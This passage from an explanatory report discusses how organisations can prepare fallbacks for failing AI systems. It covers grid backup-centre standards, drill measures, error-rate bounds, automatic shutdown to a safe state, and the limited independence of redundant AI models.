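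Electricity grids already have a requirement of this kind, but it covers the loss of a control centre, not of AI. *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, a standard from NERC, which sets reliability rules for North American grids, requires operators to have a plan that specifies who decides to use the backup. They must be able to complete the switch within two hours. Once a year they must test the plan, record how long the switch took, and run on the backup for at least two continuous hours. The main and backup arrangements must not depend on each other.

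The standard shows that a regulator can require an organisation to demonstrate its fallback, not just describe it. But the staff still have computers at the backup site, and two hours is too short to reveal fatigue or a growing backlog. The rules also allow the backup to be out of service for up to two weeks during planned work, so a grid operator can comply while having no working backup.

### What to measure in a drill

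A useful drill would record at least four things.

| Measure | How to define it | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stability | From the failure until the work has stayed within its limits for a set period, such as 30 minutes | Starting the clock at the alarm |
| Error rate | Wrong decisions as a share of all decisions, judged by someone who knows the work | Counting only the errors that staff report |
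| Backlog | Cases waiting each hour, and the time needed to clear them afterwards | Stopping the drill while the queue is still short |
| Staff coverage | Share of shifts with enough people who have passed an unaided test | Testing only the day shift |

The organisation should set a limit for each measure in advance and require the team to meet all of them in the same drill. Otherwise a team could do well on one measure at the expense of another.

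If a team makes no errors in a drill of n cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% interval). After 100 cases without an error, the rate could be 3%, and it takes about 300 to bring the limit down to 1%. The drill also needs to include difficult cases, or the result will apply only to easy work.

An office can calculate its staff coverage from the schedule and a list of who has passed the test, without running a drill. If it has 21 shifts a week and 17 of them include enough qualified people, its coverage is 81%. The office would be unprepared for a failure on any of the other four shifts, however well its best team did in the drill.

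### When a machine is the better fallback

After some failures, people can't usefully take over. If a bank's AI checks 3,000 card payments a minute and a person needs a minute for each, the bank would need 3,000 people working at once. Neither drills nor a reserve team of any realistic size can solve this. Simple automated rules, such as refusing large payments to unfamiliar shops, would make more mistakes than the AI but could start immediately and keep up with the payments.

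Some failures also happen too fast for people to take over, and Bainbridge wanted an automatic response to those that develop within a few seconds. She thought shutdown should be automatic too when it is simple and cheap. When people have time for some of the necessary actions but not all, she recommended automating some and leaving the rest to highly practised operators. The time test for manual actions can show which case applies.

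NuScale's nuclear plant design shows how much a safe way to stop the process can reduce operators' work. The regulator agreed that six licensed operators could run up to 12 reactors from one control room. Their general instruction in a serious problem is to put the plant in a safe condition, usually by shutting it down. The reactors sit in a pool that can cool them for more than 30 days after an extended loss of power. Because the operators can stop the process and take their time, they do not have to replace all of the automation by hand.

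Stopping the machine helps only if there is a safe state to stop in. An aircraft in flight has none, and neither does a patient halfway through an operation. A stop can also be safe for the machine but not for its surroundings, as when Waymo's stopped cars got in the way of emergency services. Designers therefore have to consider what would happen if every unit stopped at once for hours. A system that stops whenever its confidence is low may also stop so often that staff find a way to disable the stop.

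Where the work has to continue, an independent second system can take over faster than people can. Its value depends mostly on how independent it really is. Suppose each of two systems is unavailable 1% of the time, and a tenth of that time is due to causes that disable both, such as a shared data feed. Then

both unavailable = shared causes + (separate causes)² = 0.1% + (0.9%)² ≈ 0.108%

This is about 11 times the 0.01% that the organisation would expect if the failures were unrelated. Making the second system's own parts ten times more reliable would only reduce the figure to about 0.101%, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared causes. A separate data feed would be a better use of the money.

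Two AI models from different companies could also share a weakness that never causes an outage. If both learned from similar data, they could make the same mistake in the same unusual case, and their agreement would make the mistake look correct. A simpler system of a different kind is less likely to share the AI model's mistakes, even if it is less accurate in ordinary cases.

An operator who sees only the AI's inputs will also be misled by a faulty sensor. The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC recommends training staff to check AI output against other sources, including separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses. At a chemical plant, an operator who can walk over and listen to a pump has information that a second model on the same network does not. A clerk who works from the AI's summary has this advantage only if she can also open the original documents.

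A simple automatic backup can give the operator more time to take over. In the earlier waterworks example, a broken data link made the AI add too little disinfectant, and the operator had 20 minutes to correct it. A simple controller could detect the lost link and switch to a fixed dose that is safe for normal conditions. It would waste some disinfectant and couldn't respond to unusually dirty water, so the operator would still have to test the water and adjust the dose by hand, but might have hours to do it.
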